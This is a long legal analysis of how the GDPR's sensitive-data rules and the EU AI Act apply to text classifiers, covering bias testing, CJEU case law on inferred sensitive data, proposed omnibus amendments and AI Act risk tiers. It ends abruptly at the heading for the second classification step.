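# Sensitive data and algorithmic discrimination under the GDPR and the EU AI Act, with text classifiers as the case

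## The two laws and the discrimination they address

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) are European Union laws. The GDPR has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act regulates AI systems that companies and public bodies sell or use in the EU. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Both laws are relevant to software that treats some groups of people worse than others, and they can conflict when someone tries to find out whether a program does this.

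An employer that receives 1,000 applications might use a text classifier, software that assigns a label or score to a piece of text, to choose which CVs a recruiter will read. If 100 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the classifier passes on 300 CVs, it may have passed on 30% of each group, or it may have passed on 12 of the 100 minority applicants (12%) and 288 of the other 900 (32%). The employer can tell which happened only if it knows who belongs to the minority, but the GDPR in principle forbids it to process data on ethnic origin.

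The AI Act treats CV-sorting software as high-risk and will require its maker to look for this sort of bias. In July 2026 the EU's legislators added Article 4a, a narrow permission to use sensitive data for that search, which was needed because of how the two laws interact.

### The GDPR: rights over personal data

The GDPR protects individuals and keeps personal data moving freely between EU countries. *Chapter I*, the copy of its opening articles published by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the employer is the controller.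 A software firm that only runs the classifier for the employer is a processor, but it becomes a controller if it reuses the CVs to improve its own product.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6. Eduverse's *Lawful bases, consent and special categories* lists six: consent, a contract with the person (or steps the person requests before one), a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, provided the individual's interests do not outweigh them. An employer that screens applications can usually rely on one of these bases.

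*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal a person's race or ethnic origin, political views, religious or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these special-category data, or sensitive data for short. There are ten exceptions, including explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, legal claims, and substantial public interest. To process sensitive data, a controller needs both an Article 6 basis and one of these Article 9 exceptions, according to the commentary in ISW Legal's *Chapter 2 · Principles*.

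Testing software for bias is not one of the ten exceptions. The nearest fit is substantial public interest, but a controller can rely on it only if an EU or national law provides for the processing and contains safeguards. Without such a law, if an employer wants to compare its classifier's results by ethnic group, its main remaining option is to ask applicants for explicit consent.

### The AI Act: safety rules for a product

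The AI Act comes from product regulation. *Recital 9*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, links the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules. Under this scheme, a manufacturer shows before sale that its product meets set requirements, attaches the CE mark, and answers to market surveillance authorities. The Act's stated purpose, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act therefore mostly imposes duties on companies and leaves enforcement to regulators, whereas the GDPR gives a job applicant rights against the controller.

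Those duties fall chiefly on two roles. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act's definitions, describes a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system professionally under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so an employer that builds a CV classifier in-house is both provider and deployer. The Act also covers a provider outside the EU if it sells its system there, or if people in the EU use the system's output.

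The AI Act assigns roles based on the product and the GDPR based on who makes decisions about data, so the roles do not correspond one to one. A vendor can be the provider of a classifier, the controller of the CVs it trained the model on, and only a processor for the CVs its customer now submits.

How much the Act demands depends on the use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk:

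- The Act prohibits nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- High-risk uses are lawful under conditions such as risk assessment, good data, logging, documentation and human oversight. One of the Commission's examples is CV-sorting software for recruitment.
- Some systems carry transparency duties. A chatbot's users, for instance, should know that they are dealing with a machine.
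- The remaining systems, which the Commission calls the vast majority, face almost no rules under the Act. Spam filters are the usual example.

A system can fall under two risk levels at once, as a chatbot that ranks job candidates would. The lowest level also carries more obligations than official summaries suggest. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act*, an overview for the general public, says that spam filters "can be used freely". Yet the Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff in learning about AI, and the GDPR applies in full to a filter that reads people's email, because it processes personal data.

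### Article 2(7): the GDPR stays in force

Article 2(7) of the AI Act settles the relation between the two laws. EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR, without prejudice to Articles 4a and 59. Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing schemes. Before July 2026, the clause referred to Article 4a's predecessor, Article 10(5). The *Article 2* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows both wordings, and the principle is the same in each.

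The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to *Recital 10*, providers and deployers keep all their obligations as controllers or processors, and individuals keep their rights, including those on fully automated decisions. *Recital 63* matters for bias testing because it states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other laws, and that the Act does not supply a legal ground for processing personal data, including sensitive data, unless it specifically provides for one.

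Under Recital 63 of the AI Act, a provider's duty to look for bias does not by itself permit it to collect ethnic data. A legal obligation can serve as a basis for processing under Article 6 of the GDPR, but Article 9 has no matching general exception. Without a specific provision, a provider could therefore be required to examine its system for ethnic bias without being allowed to use the most direct evidence.

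The AI Act also leaves equality law in force. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 45* states that practices prohibited by EU data protection or non-discrimination law remain prohibited, so a classifier can carry the CE mark and still discriminate unlawfully.

The two laws also begin to apply at different times. The GDPR applies from the time the developer collects its first CV. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a system is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions, and requires this work to comply with other EU law.

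### Direct and indirect discrimination

Article 3 of the AI Act defines some seventy terms, but not "bias" or "discrimination". Discrimination is defined in EU equality law, which consists mainly of directives that member states write into their national law. Directive 2000/43 covers discrimination based on racial and ethnic origin. Directive 2000/78 covers discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and several other directives cover sex. A characteristic on which these laws forbid discrimination is called a protected ground.

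Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than they treat or would treat another person in a comparable situation. For example, a classifier that subtracts points for a stated ethnic origin discriminates directly, even if the employer intends no harm. Leaving the characteristic out of the data does not always prevent direct discrimination, because a proxy, a feature that correlates with the characteristic, can stand in for it. In *Dekker* (1990) the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground. It is less clear when a pattern that a model has learned from thousands of CVs, and that nobody wrote down, amounts to direct discrimination. Whether discrimination is direct matters because the law allows direct discrimination only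 under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement, although the exceptions for age are wider.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the employer can justify it objectively by a legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means. If a classifier marks down the small grammatical slips typical of people writing in a second language, it applies the same standard to everyone, but members of some ethnic groups will lose more points. An employer hiring copy-editors could probably defend that, while one hiring warehouse staff would struggle to. An employer can sometimes detect direct discrimination by inspecting a classifier's inputs, or by changing the name on a CV and running the classifier again. Detecting indirect discrimination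 requires comparing outcomes across groups, so the employer needs records of who belongs to which group, or some substitute for them. The GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data causes the most difficulty here.

### Sensitive data and protected grounds compared

The Article 9 list and the list of protected grounds overlap without matching.

| Characteristic | Special-category data under Article 9? | Protected ground in the EU equality directives? |
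|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes: work, education, social protection, goods and services |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes: work |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes: work |
| Disability | Usually, as health data | Yes: work |
| Illness short of disability | Yes, as health data | No |
| Sex | No | Yes: work, social security, goods and services |
| Age | No | Yes: work |
| Political opinions | Yes | No |
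| Trade union membership | Yes | No |

National laws often go further than the directives. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also has a longer list of protected characteristics, including political opinion, genetic features and language, but it mainly binds the EU's institutions and the member states when they apply EU law.

An employer needs only an Article 6 basis to compare its classifier's results for men and women, or for applicants over and under fifty. To compare results by ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and, in most cases, disability, it also needs an Article 9 exception. Bias testing is therefore likely to concentrate on sex and age, even if a given classifier treats other groups worse. Language is a particular concern for text classifiers because a dialect or a second-language style can be a close proxy for ethnic origin, yet neither Article 9 nor the directives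 list language.

### Where personal data sit in a text classifier

Text classifiers come in two main forms. The first is a small model trained for the task. A developer collects texts, pairs each with a label such as "invited" or "rejected", and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The second is a large language model that labels each text by following the developer's written instruction, without any training specific to the task. Both kinds sort spam, flag abusive posts, route complaints and rank CVs. Personal data can enter at four points.

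The most obvious place to find personal data is the input text. A CV contains a name, an address and a work history, and often details about other people, such as referees. It may also hint at sensitive information, such as the applicant's religion through a post in a church choir, or their health through a gap explained by illness. The Court of Justice has read Article 9 of the GDPR broadly enough to cover some inferences of this kind.

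Training labels are personal data when they record decisions about identifiable people. If past recruiters undervalued minority applicants, a model trained on labels from their decisions will tend to do the same. A language model that works from an instruction doesn't need such labels, but developers often include a few worked examples in the instruction, and these may be real CVs.

Many systems also store a representation of each text, typically a vector, which is a long list of numbers that encodes the text's content. The vector contains no name, but it is still personal data if the employer can trace it to an applicant. Data also stay personal when code numbers replace the names in a file and someone keeps the key, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation.

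The output score is also personal data once it is linked to an applicant. Producing it is normally profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, listing performance at work as the first example. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definitions of profiling and special categories of data by reference.

These four lack group labels because a classifier can work without them. To test for ethnic bias, an employer has to create or obtain a sensitive record that would not otherwise exist. That record can leak or be used for other purposes, so the GDPR's caution has a practical basis here.

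### The timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, added Article 4a. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it, partly because the procedure had several steps. According to the Official Journal, Parliament voted on its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the two institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

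Besides adding Article 4a, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and the national authorities that would oversee the system had not been set up on time. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
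| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

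Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which already applies, so a provider may rely on its permission before the duty to look for bias begins.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before the relevant date is subject to the Act's rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A vendor that launches a CV classifier in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep selling it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. If the vendor intends the system for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030. The GDPR and equality law have no such exemption and apply to the classifier from its first day of use.

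## When text counts as sensitive data and when it may be used

People often reveal their health or religion in complaints and support requests, usually without intending to. For example, a customer who asks to pay later because of chemotherapy reveals a cancer diagnosis. The company may run a classifier on that message only if the message falls outside the prohibition in Article 9(1) of the GDPR or an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The Court of Justice has read the prohibition broadly and the exceptions narrowly, so much ordinary text falls under Article 9 without an exception that clearly applies.

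### The wording of Article 9(1)

Article 9(1) of the GDPR uses different words for different kinds of data. It prohibits processing data "revealing" ethnicity, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The prohibition also covers all genetic data, but it covers biometric data only if the controller processes them to identify someone uniquely.

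"Revealing" easily covers facts that a reader has to infer. An employee's request for shorter shifts during Ramadan reveals a religion without stating it. "Concerning" sounds narrower, as if the text had to be explicitly about the person's health. On that reading, a sentence about a customer's diabetes would be health data, but an order for insulin needles might not be.

The legislators wrote a purpose into the biometric clause but not into the others. The wording therefore gives little support to a developer who argues that illnesses mentioned in complaints should not count as sensitive data because the model is only trained to route the complaints to the right department.

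Text counts as sensitive data only if it is personal data. A message saying that the sender's son has asthma reveals health data about the son if someone could work out who he is, even though he never wrote to the company. A message saying only that flu is going round the office doesn't count, because it doesn't reveal any particular person's health.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) addressed the difference between "revealing" and "concerning" in a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law (C-184/20). The law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The case arose after one director refused to file. The declaration did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but readers could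 often infer it from the partner's name. The CJEU held that publishing data that allows this inference is processing of special-category data.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had observed that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link than "revealing". The Court declined to apply separate tests to the two words. It noted that the GDPR defines data concerning health as data that "reveal" something about a person's health status, and that a wide reading suits the law's aim of protecting private life. Data can therefore be sensitive even if a reader can learn the sensitive fact only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

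That ruling concerned publication on a website, where an unlimited number of people can draw the inference. A year later, the Court applied the same reading to data that a company keeps for its own use. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine Facebook accounts with records of users' activity on other websites and apps without their consent. Visits to some of those sites, such as a political party's or a dating service's, can reveal a lot about a person. In *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the CJEU held that collecting data on such visits and linking it to an account counts as processing sensitive data if the data can reveal a sensitive fact. The national court had to check whether it could. According to a summary by IEU Monitoring, a news service, it made no difference whether the fact concerned the user or somebody else.

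DLA Piper (2023), a law firm, quotes the Court as saying in the same judgment that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whatever the controller was trying to find out. A developer therefore cannot claim that it isn't processing sensitive facts in text just because it never wanted them.

If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Suppose that one message in 1,000 contains a sensitive fact, and that these messages occur at random. The chance that a corpus of 5,000 messages contains none is 0.999^5,000, which is less than 1%. If the developer first runs a filter that catches 95% of the sensitive messages, the chance that none remain rises to about 78%. In a corpus of a million messages,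 however, the same filter would miss about 50, so the corpus would almost certainly still contain sensitive data.

The question of how certain the inference must be reached the Court in a case about a German pharmacy, the Lindenapotheke, which sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon (C-21/23). A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacy processed customers' health data without their consent. The data were the customer's name, delivery address and order details. Fratini (2024) reports that Advocate General Szpunar would not have counted these as health data insofar as they allowed "only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" about the buyer's health. For example, someone who orders hay fever tablets may be buying them for a relative or in case they are needed later.

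In October 2024 the Court disagreed with its adviser. It ruled that data on medicine purchases are health data if they allow conclusions about an identifiable person's health, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*. The Court accepted that such a conclusion may hold only with some probability, since the buyer may not take the medicine. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* describes the ruling as confirming the broad interpretation of special-category data.

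### Does almost every text become sensitive?

*CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, a Van Bael & Bellis client note on C-184/20, warned of far-reaching consequences. In text, a surname can hint at ethnic origin, a request for a halal meal at religion, a gap in a CV at illness, and small grammatical slips at a different first language. If every such hint counts, and one sensitive item makes a whole dataset sensitive, then nearly every mailbox, CV database and discussion forum consists of special-category data. The ordinary rules in Article 6 would then rarely be enough to decide a case. A prohibition that offices breach just by opening their email would also do little to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones.

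The reply is that information from which a sensitive trait can be inferred may do the same harm as an explicit statement. A gay man whose husband's name appears on a government website is as exposed as if the site had stated his sexual orientation. A rule that protected only explicit statements would also be easy to avoid, because a company could store purchases instead of diagnoses and lose very little information. This argument is stronger now that software can draw the inferences. A model can predict the religion or health of a million writers for a few euros, from clues that no human reader would have bothered to follow up.

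The broad reading also has limits. In each of the three cases, the data had a fairly strong link to a particular attribute of an identifiable person. In the Meta case, the Court left it to the national court to determine whether the browsing records were sensitive.

Still, the Court has never set a threshold, and on this point the objection stands. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, proposed a limit in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. Under those guidelines, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not special-category data in itself, but it becomes so when someone processes it to deduce facts about health. This test depends on the controller's purpose, which seems to be irrelevant under C-252/21. Regulators will probably keep using some limit of this kind, because without one every street camera would breach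 Article 9. But a developer who relies on such a limit takes a legal risk, which grows with the strength of the clues in the text.

### The test applied to a classifier

The chemotherapy message is clearly sensitive data, because it states a fact about the sender's health and the company knows who the sender is. This is true even though the classifier only decides whether the message goes to billing or technical support.

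It is less clear whether a name counts as sensitive data. The Court has not ruled on whether a surname alone reveals ethnic origin. Many surnames are weak evidence of it, and marriage, adoption and migration weaken the connection further. If a CV also names the applicant's husband or wife, the combination may reveal sexual orientation, and C-184/20 applies almost directly. The doubt about surnames disappears when a developer uses them to guess each applicant's ethnic group, as people sometimes do to test for bias, because the purpose of the processing is then to infer ethnic origin and the result is a record of it.

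Dialect raises the same problem in a weaker form. Bavarian spellings suggest that a writer comes from Bavaria, but region of origin is not on the Article 9 list. Phrasing typical of people whose first language is Turkish suggests an ethnic origin, although the inference will be wrong for many writers. After the Lindenapotheke judgment, a developer can't dismiss such a clue merely because it is uncertain. But a court could reasonably treat phrasing differently from medicines, because a medicine is made to treat a condition and no comparable link exists between a turn of phrase and an ethnic group.

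Some developers delete the original texts and keep only the vectors that represent them, but the vectors can still reveal what the texts said. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words each) exactly from their vectors. Even when nobody can recover the wording, a developer can often train a small second model to detect a single attribute, such as the mention of an illness, directly from the vector. If the developer can also trace the vector to a person, it reveals the same information about that person as the text did.

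The classifier's output needs to be assessed separately from its input, because either can be sensitive when the other is not. The label "billing" on the chemotherapy message is ordinary data, but the label "probable depression" on a rambling letter to an insurer is health data, even if the letter never mentions a mood. It remains health data if the writer is well, since under C-252/21 the information does not have to be correct. A high error rate is therefore no defence, and it adds a second problem, because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected.

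### Why legitimate interests are never enough

Private companies that train classifiers usually rely on legitimate interests, the most flexible of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A company that wants to answer its customers faster can often show that it needs their messages to do so and that the customers' interests do not outweigh its own.

A controller cannot rely on legitimate interests to satisfy Article 9, because they are not among the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). Under Article 6, the controller first weighs its interests against those of the people whose data it processes, and a regulator or court may later check that assessment. For sensitive data, the legislators did the weighing in advance and listed the cases in which processing may go ahead. Article 9 would add nothing to Article 6 if a controller could satisfy it by repeating its Article 6 assessment.

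Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case Part 2*, expects only two of the ten exceptions to be relevant in most business settings, one of them consent.

### The exceptions a developer might try

Explicit consent works best when a company deals directly with the person and can offer a real choice. The person has to agree by a clear statement to a specified purpose, and may withdraw consent at any time. A mental-health app could ask its users whether it may use their messages to train a classifier, and leave the service unchanged for those who refuse. An employer can less easily rely on consent, because an applicant who fears losing the job does not choose freely. People also write about each other, and a customer who mentions a neighbour's diagnosis cannot consent on the neighbour's behalf. If someone withdraws consent, deleting their message from a database is simple,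 but removing its influence from a trained model may mean training the model again.

Developers who collect text from the internet tend to look first at the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, which the Court has interpreted narrowly. In C-252/21 it held that visiting a website does not make the visit public. Even clicking "like" or "share" makes the information public only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that open it to everyone. The advisory firm Baker Tilly notes in its summary that this choice must be explicit.

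The Court went further in *Schrems* (C-446/21), decided on the same day as the Lindenapotheke case. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. Facebook had been showing him advertisements aimed at gay people, and Meta held data about his activity on other companies' websites and apps. The Court accepted that the remark may have made his sexual orientation public, but held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, obtained from those sites and apps, to personalise advertising. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, calls this interpretation restrictive.

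A developer who scrapes a corpus would therefore have to check, for every sensitive post, whether the author was writing about themselves and knowingly addressing the general public, which nobody can do for a million posts. A post about a friend's illness fails this test however public it is, because the friend did not publish it. A CV sent to one employer also fails, because it isn't public.

The employment law exception covers processing that is necessary for obligations and rights under employment, social security and social protection law, provided that EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises it and contains safeguards. An employer can rely on it to record that an applicant needs a sign-language interpreter at the interview, because equality law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. No such obligation requires an employer to rank 1,000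 CVs by computer, and convenience alone does not bring that ranking within the exception.

The exception for substantial public interest also needs a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot rely on it just by declaring that its classifier serves the public. The research exception is similar, although national legislators have made more use of it. For example, Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble defines research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. A university that trains a hate-speech classifier on forum posts may well qualify, but a vendor that sells the finished classifier will find it hard to argue that each customer's daily use of it is still research.

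Hospitals and doctors have a separate exception for diagnosis and treatment by staff bound to secrecy. It could cover a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency, but would not cover the same program at a travel company that happens to receive messages about illness.

None of these exceptions suits the company that received the chemotherapy message. The company did not ask for the information, and it has to store and read the email whether or not it uses a classifier. Privacy lawyers have known about this gap in the GDPR for years, but it became more pressing when companies began to collect billions of words of text.

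### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

In July 2026, the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* for consultation, so the final text may differ. The guidelines cover private organisations that scrape text from the internet to train generative models, or that reuse a dataset somebody else has scraped. A developer who uses scraped examples to turn a language model into a classifier is close to this situation. Training on a company's own customer emails is outside the guidelines' scope, although they note that data protection law applies there too.

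The board confirmed that scraping sensitive data requires an Article 9(2) exception as well as an Article 6 basis. It then offered developers some relief, based on a 2019 judgment about search engines (*GC and Others*, C-136/17). Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. The Court held that the Article 9 prohibition applies to a search engine operator, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator must examine a page when someone asks it to remove a link to that page, but need not screen the whole web beforehand.

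The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally and that remain in the corpus as a residue. The developer must have taken technical and organisational measures to prevent both the collection and the spread of such data, and must assess each case separately. The draft suggests a number of measures:

- Before collecting, the developer can consider synthetic text, define precisely which pages to take, and leave out websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data. A patients' forum would be an obvious candidate.
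- After collecting, it can filter the text for recognisable patterns, replace real data with synthetic data, or anonymise or pseudonymise what is left.

Pattern filters work well for phone numbers but much less well for illnesses, which people describe in many different ways. To find mentions of illness, a developer would need a classifier that detects sensitive passages, and running that classifier also processes sensitive data. A strict reading of Article 9 would therefore forbid the most effective way to comply with it. The EDPB avoids this absurd result by treating filtering as something a responsible developer should do.

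The comparison with search engines is imperfect, however. A search engine points to pages that others have published, and it can drop a link within minutes. A developer chooses the sources, copies the text and builds a product from it, and cannot easily remove a single sentence from a trained model. The best argument for treating them alike is that both handle more text than anyone could read in advance. A court might accept this argument for a developer who used a web-wide corpus but reject it for one who scraped three websites and could have reviewed them first.

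### The proposed exception for AI

The European Commission has proposed a written rule to replace this argument by analogy. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws proposed in November 2025. The package would add an eleventh exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI systems and models. The developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found some in its training, validation or test data, or in the model itself, it would have to remove them. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, it would have to keep the data from influencing the system's outputs and from reaching third parties. The exception would not help an employer who wants to collect data on ethnic origin to test a classifier for bias, because it covers only data that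 the developer has tried to avoid collecting.

A companion provision, Article 88c, dealt with Article 6. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that it would have stated expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI. The two provisions complement each other because a developer whose corpus contains some sensitive data must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9.

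The main argument for Article 9(2)(k) follows from the calculation above. No large corpus is free of sensitive data, so under C-252/21 the GDPR arguably prohibits training on any of them. No developer can obey that prohibition, so it protects nobody, whereas a written exception would at least attach enforceable duties to what companies already do. Aura Salla, a centre-right Finnish politician and one of the two members leading the work in the European Parliament, argues more broadly that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports her remarks and those of her opponents in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

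Latvia argued, in comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), that an exception for AI alone would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The objection has some force, because an archive or a search index full of incidental health data would not benefit from the exception. The exception for incidental or residual data also needs a clearer scope, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If one in five messages to a health insurer describes an illness, it is hard to call that information residual. The allowance for "disproportionate effort" could also reward companies for scraping more text, since they could more easily claim that cleaning it would take too much effort.

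Digital-rights groups have directed most of their criticism at Article 88c. EDRi (2026), a European network of such groups, opposed it in a position paper in February. For a time they seemed to be winning in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, because the compromise under discussion in June 2026 dropped the article. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the pro-reform blog Truth on the Market, complained that the Council would deliver less than the Commission had proposed.

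The Council's negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, restores the rule on legitimate interests, renumbered as Article 88bis, and keeps a narrow exception for sensitive data. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the data may be in the training material only incidentally and as a residue, and the company must delete what it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. On this account the Council is stricter than the Commission, because a company would have to delete the data whenever that is possible, even if it takes disproportionate effort. The exception would also be more useful for training corpora than for the messages a company receives every day, so it might still be unclear whether the company may use the chemotherapy email.

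Observers disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the organisation that Schrems founded, calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful automatically. noyb adds that the article's safeguards refer to duties companies already have. On Cornelißen's reading, companies would still have to weigh the interests of the people concerned, because the provision refers to legitimate interests under Article 6, which include that step. Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, but noyb has a point about the practical effect, since a company that can cite an article naming AI training as a legitimate interest starts the weighing with an advantage.

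Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany had nevertheless pressed for looser rules than the current ones, including a plan to exempt certain companies from the GDPR altogether, and noyb counts it among the supporters of the AI provision. Estonia, by contrast, had objected to the provision on grounds of technological neutrality, as had Bulgaria and Latvia.

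The Council's position would also affect developers who buy text rather than collect it. A new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people it describes, and Article 9 does not apply to non-personal data. This could make tables of numbers much simpler to use, but it would help less with free text, because a letter with the name deleted may still mention the writer's village, job and operation date.

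Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its negotiators presented a first draft on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft that would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some of the proposed relief for companies. Salla's fellow negotiator, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, has said that she will accept no compromises on data protection. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must do so before it can begin negotiating with the Council.

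As of December 2026, Article 9 still has its ten original exceptions. A developer who finds health data in a scraped corpus can cite the EDPB's draft interpretation of a judgment about search engines, if it can show what it did to keep such data out.

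## How the AI Act sorts text classifiers by risk

Article 9 of the GDPR applies to a text because of what the text reveals. A classifier's obligations under the AI Act depend on what its provider means it to do. The provider has to work this out before selling the system or putting it into service, in four steps:

1. If Article 5 prohibits the practice, nobody may sell or use the system for it.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares the system's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. If the purpose is not there, the system is usually not high-risk.
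3. If the purpose is there, the provider can still avoid high-risk status through one of four exemptions in Article 6(3).
4. No exemption is available if the system profiles people.

The most detailed guide to these steps, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is not yet final. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out only on 19 May. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

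Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them, so a provider that disagrees with the Commission should document its reasons.

The four steps apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. This definition covers trained classifiers and prompted language models, but not a filter that deletes every post containing a word from a list that a forum's staff wrote by hand. The GDPR applies to the filter as much as to the classifiers and language models.

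### Step 1: prohibited practices

Several of the nine prohibited practices, such as scraping the internet for faces, do not involve classifying text. The newest ban, on systems that generate intimate images without consent, gives providers a reason to use text classifiers. The preamble to the AI Omnibus lists content classification and filtering among the safeguards that can keep an image generator lawful.

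The ban on social scoring can apply to text classifiers. It covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment. That treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Suppose a letting agency uses a classifier to score applicants for aggression, based on three years of their posts on a football forum, and turns away those with high scores. The posts have nothing to do with renting a flat, so the agency would probably breach the ban. A forum that suspends a user for ten abusive posts probably would not, because the penalty is proportionate to the behaviour and applies in the same context.

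Article 5 also prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Annex III, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists as high-risk the systems police use to assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. A program that predicts who will commit burglary solely from the temperament people show in their posts is therefore illegal, while one that also weighs evidence of a crime may be lawful under conditions. Adding a token fact, such as an old parking fine, should not get a developer around the ban, because Article 5 exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity.

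The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people could apply to a lender that uses a classifier to find messages from desperate people and then pushes them into ruinous loans. The bans on emotion recognition at work or in education and on biometric categorisation apply to very little text because of the definition of biometric data, discussed below.

### Step 2: the intended purpose and Annex III

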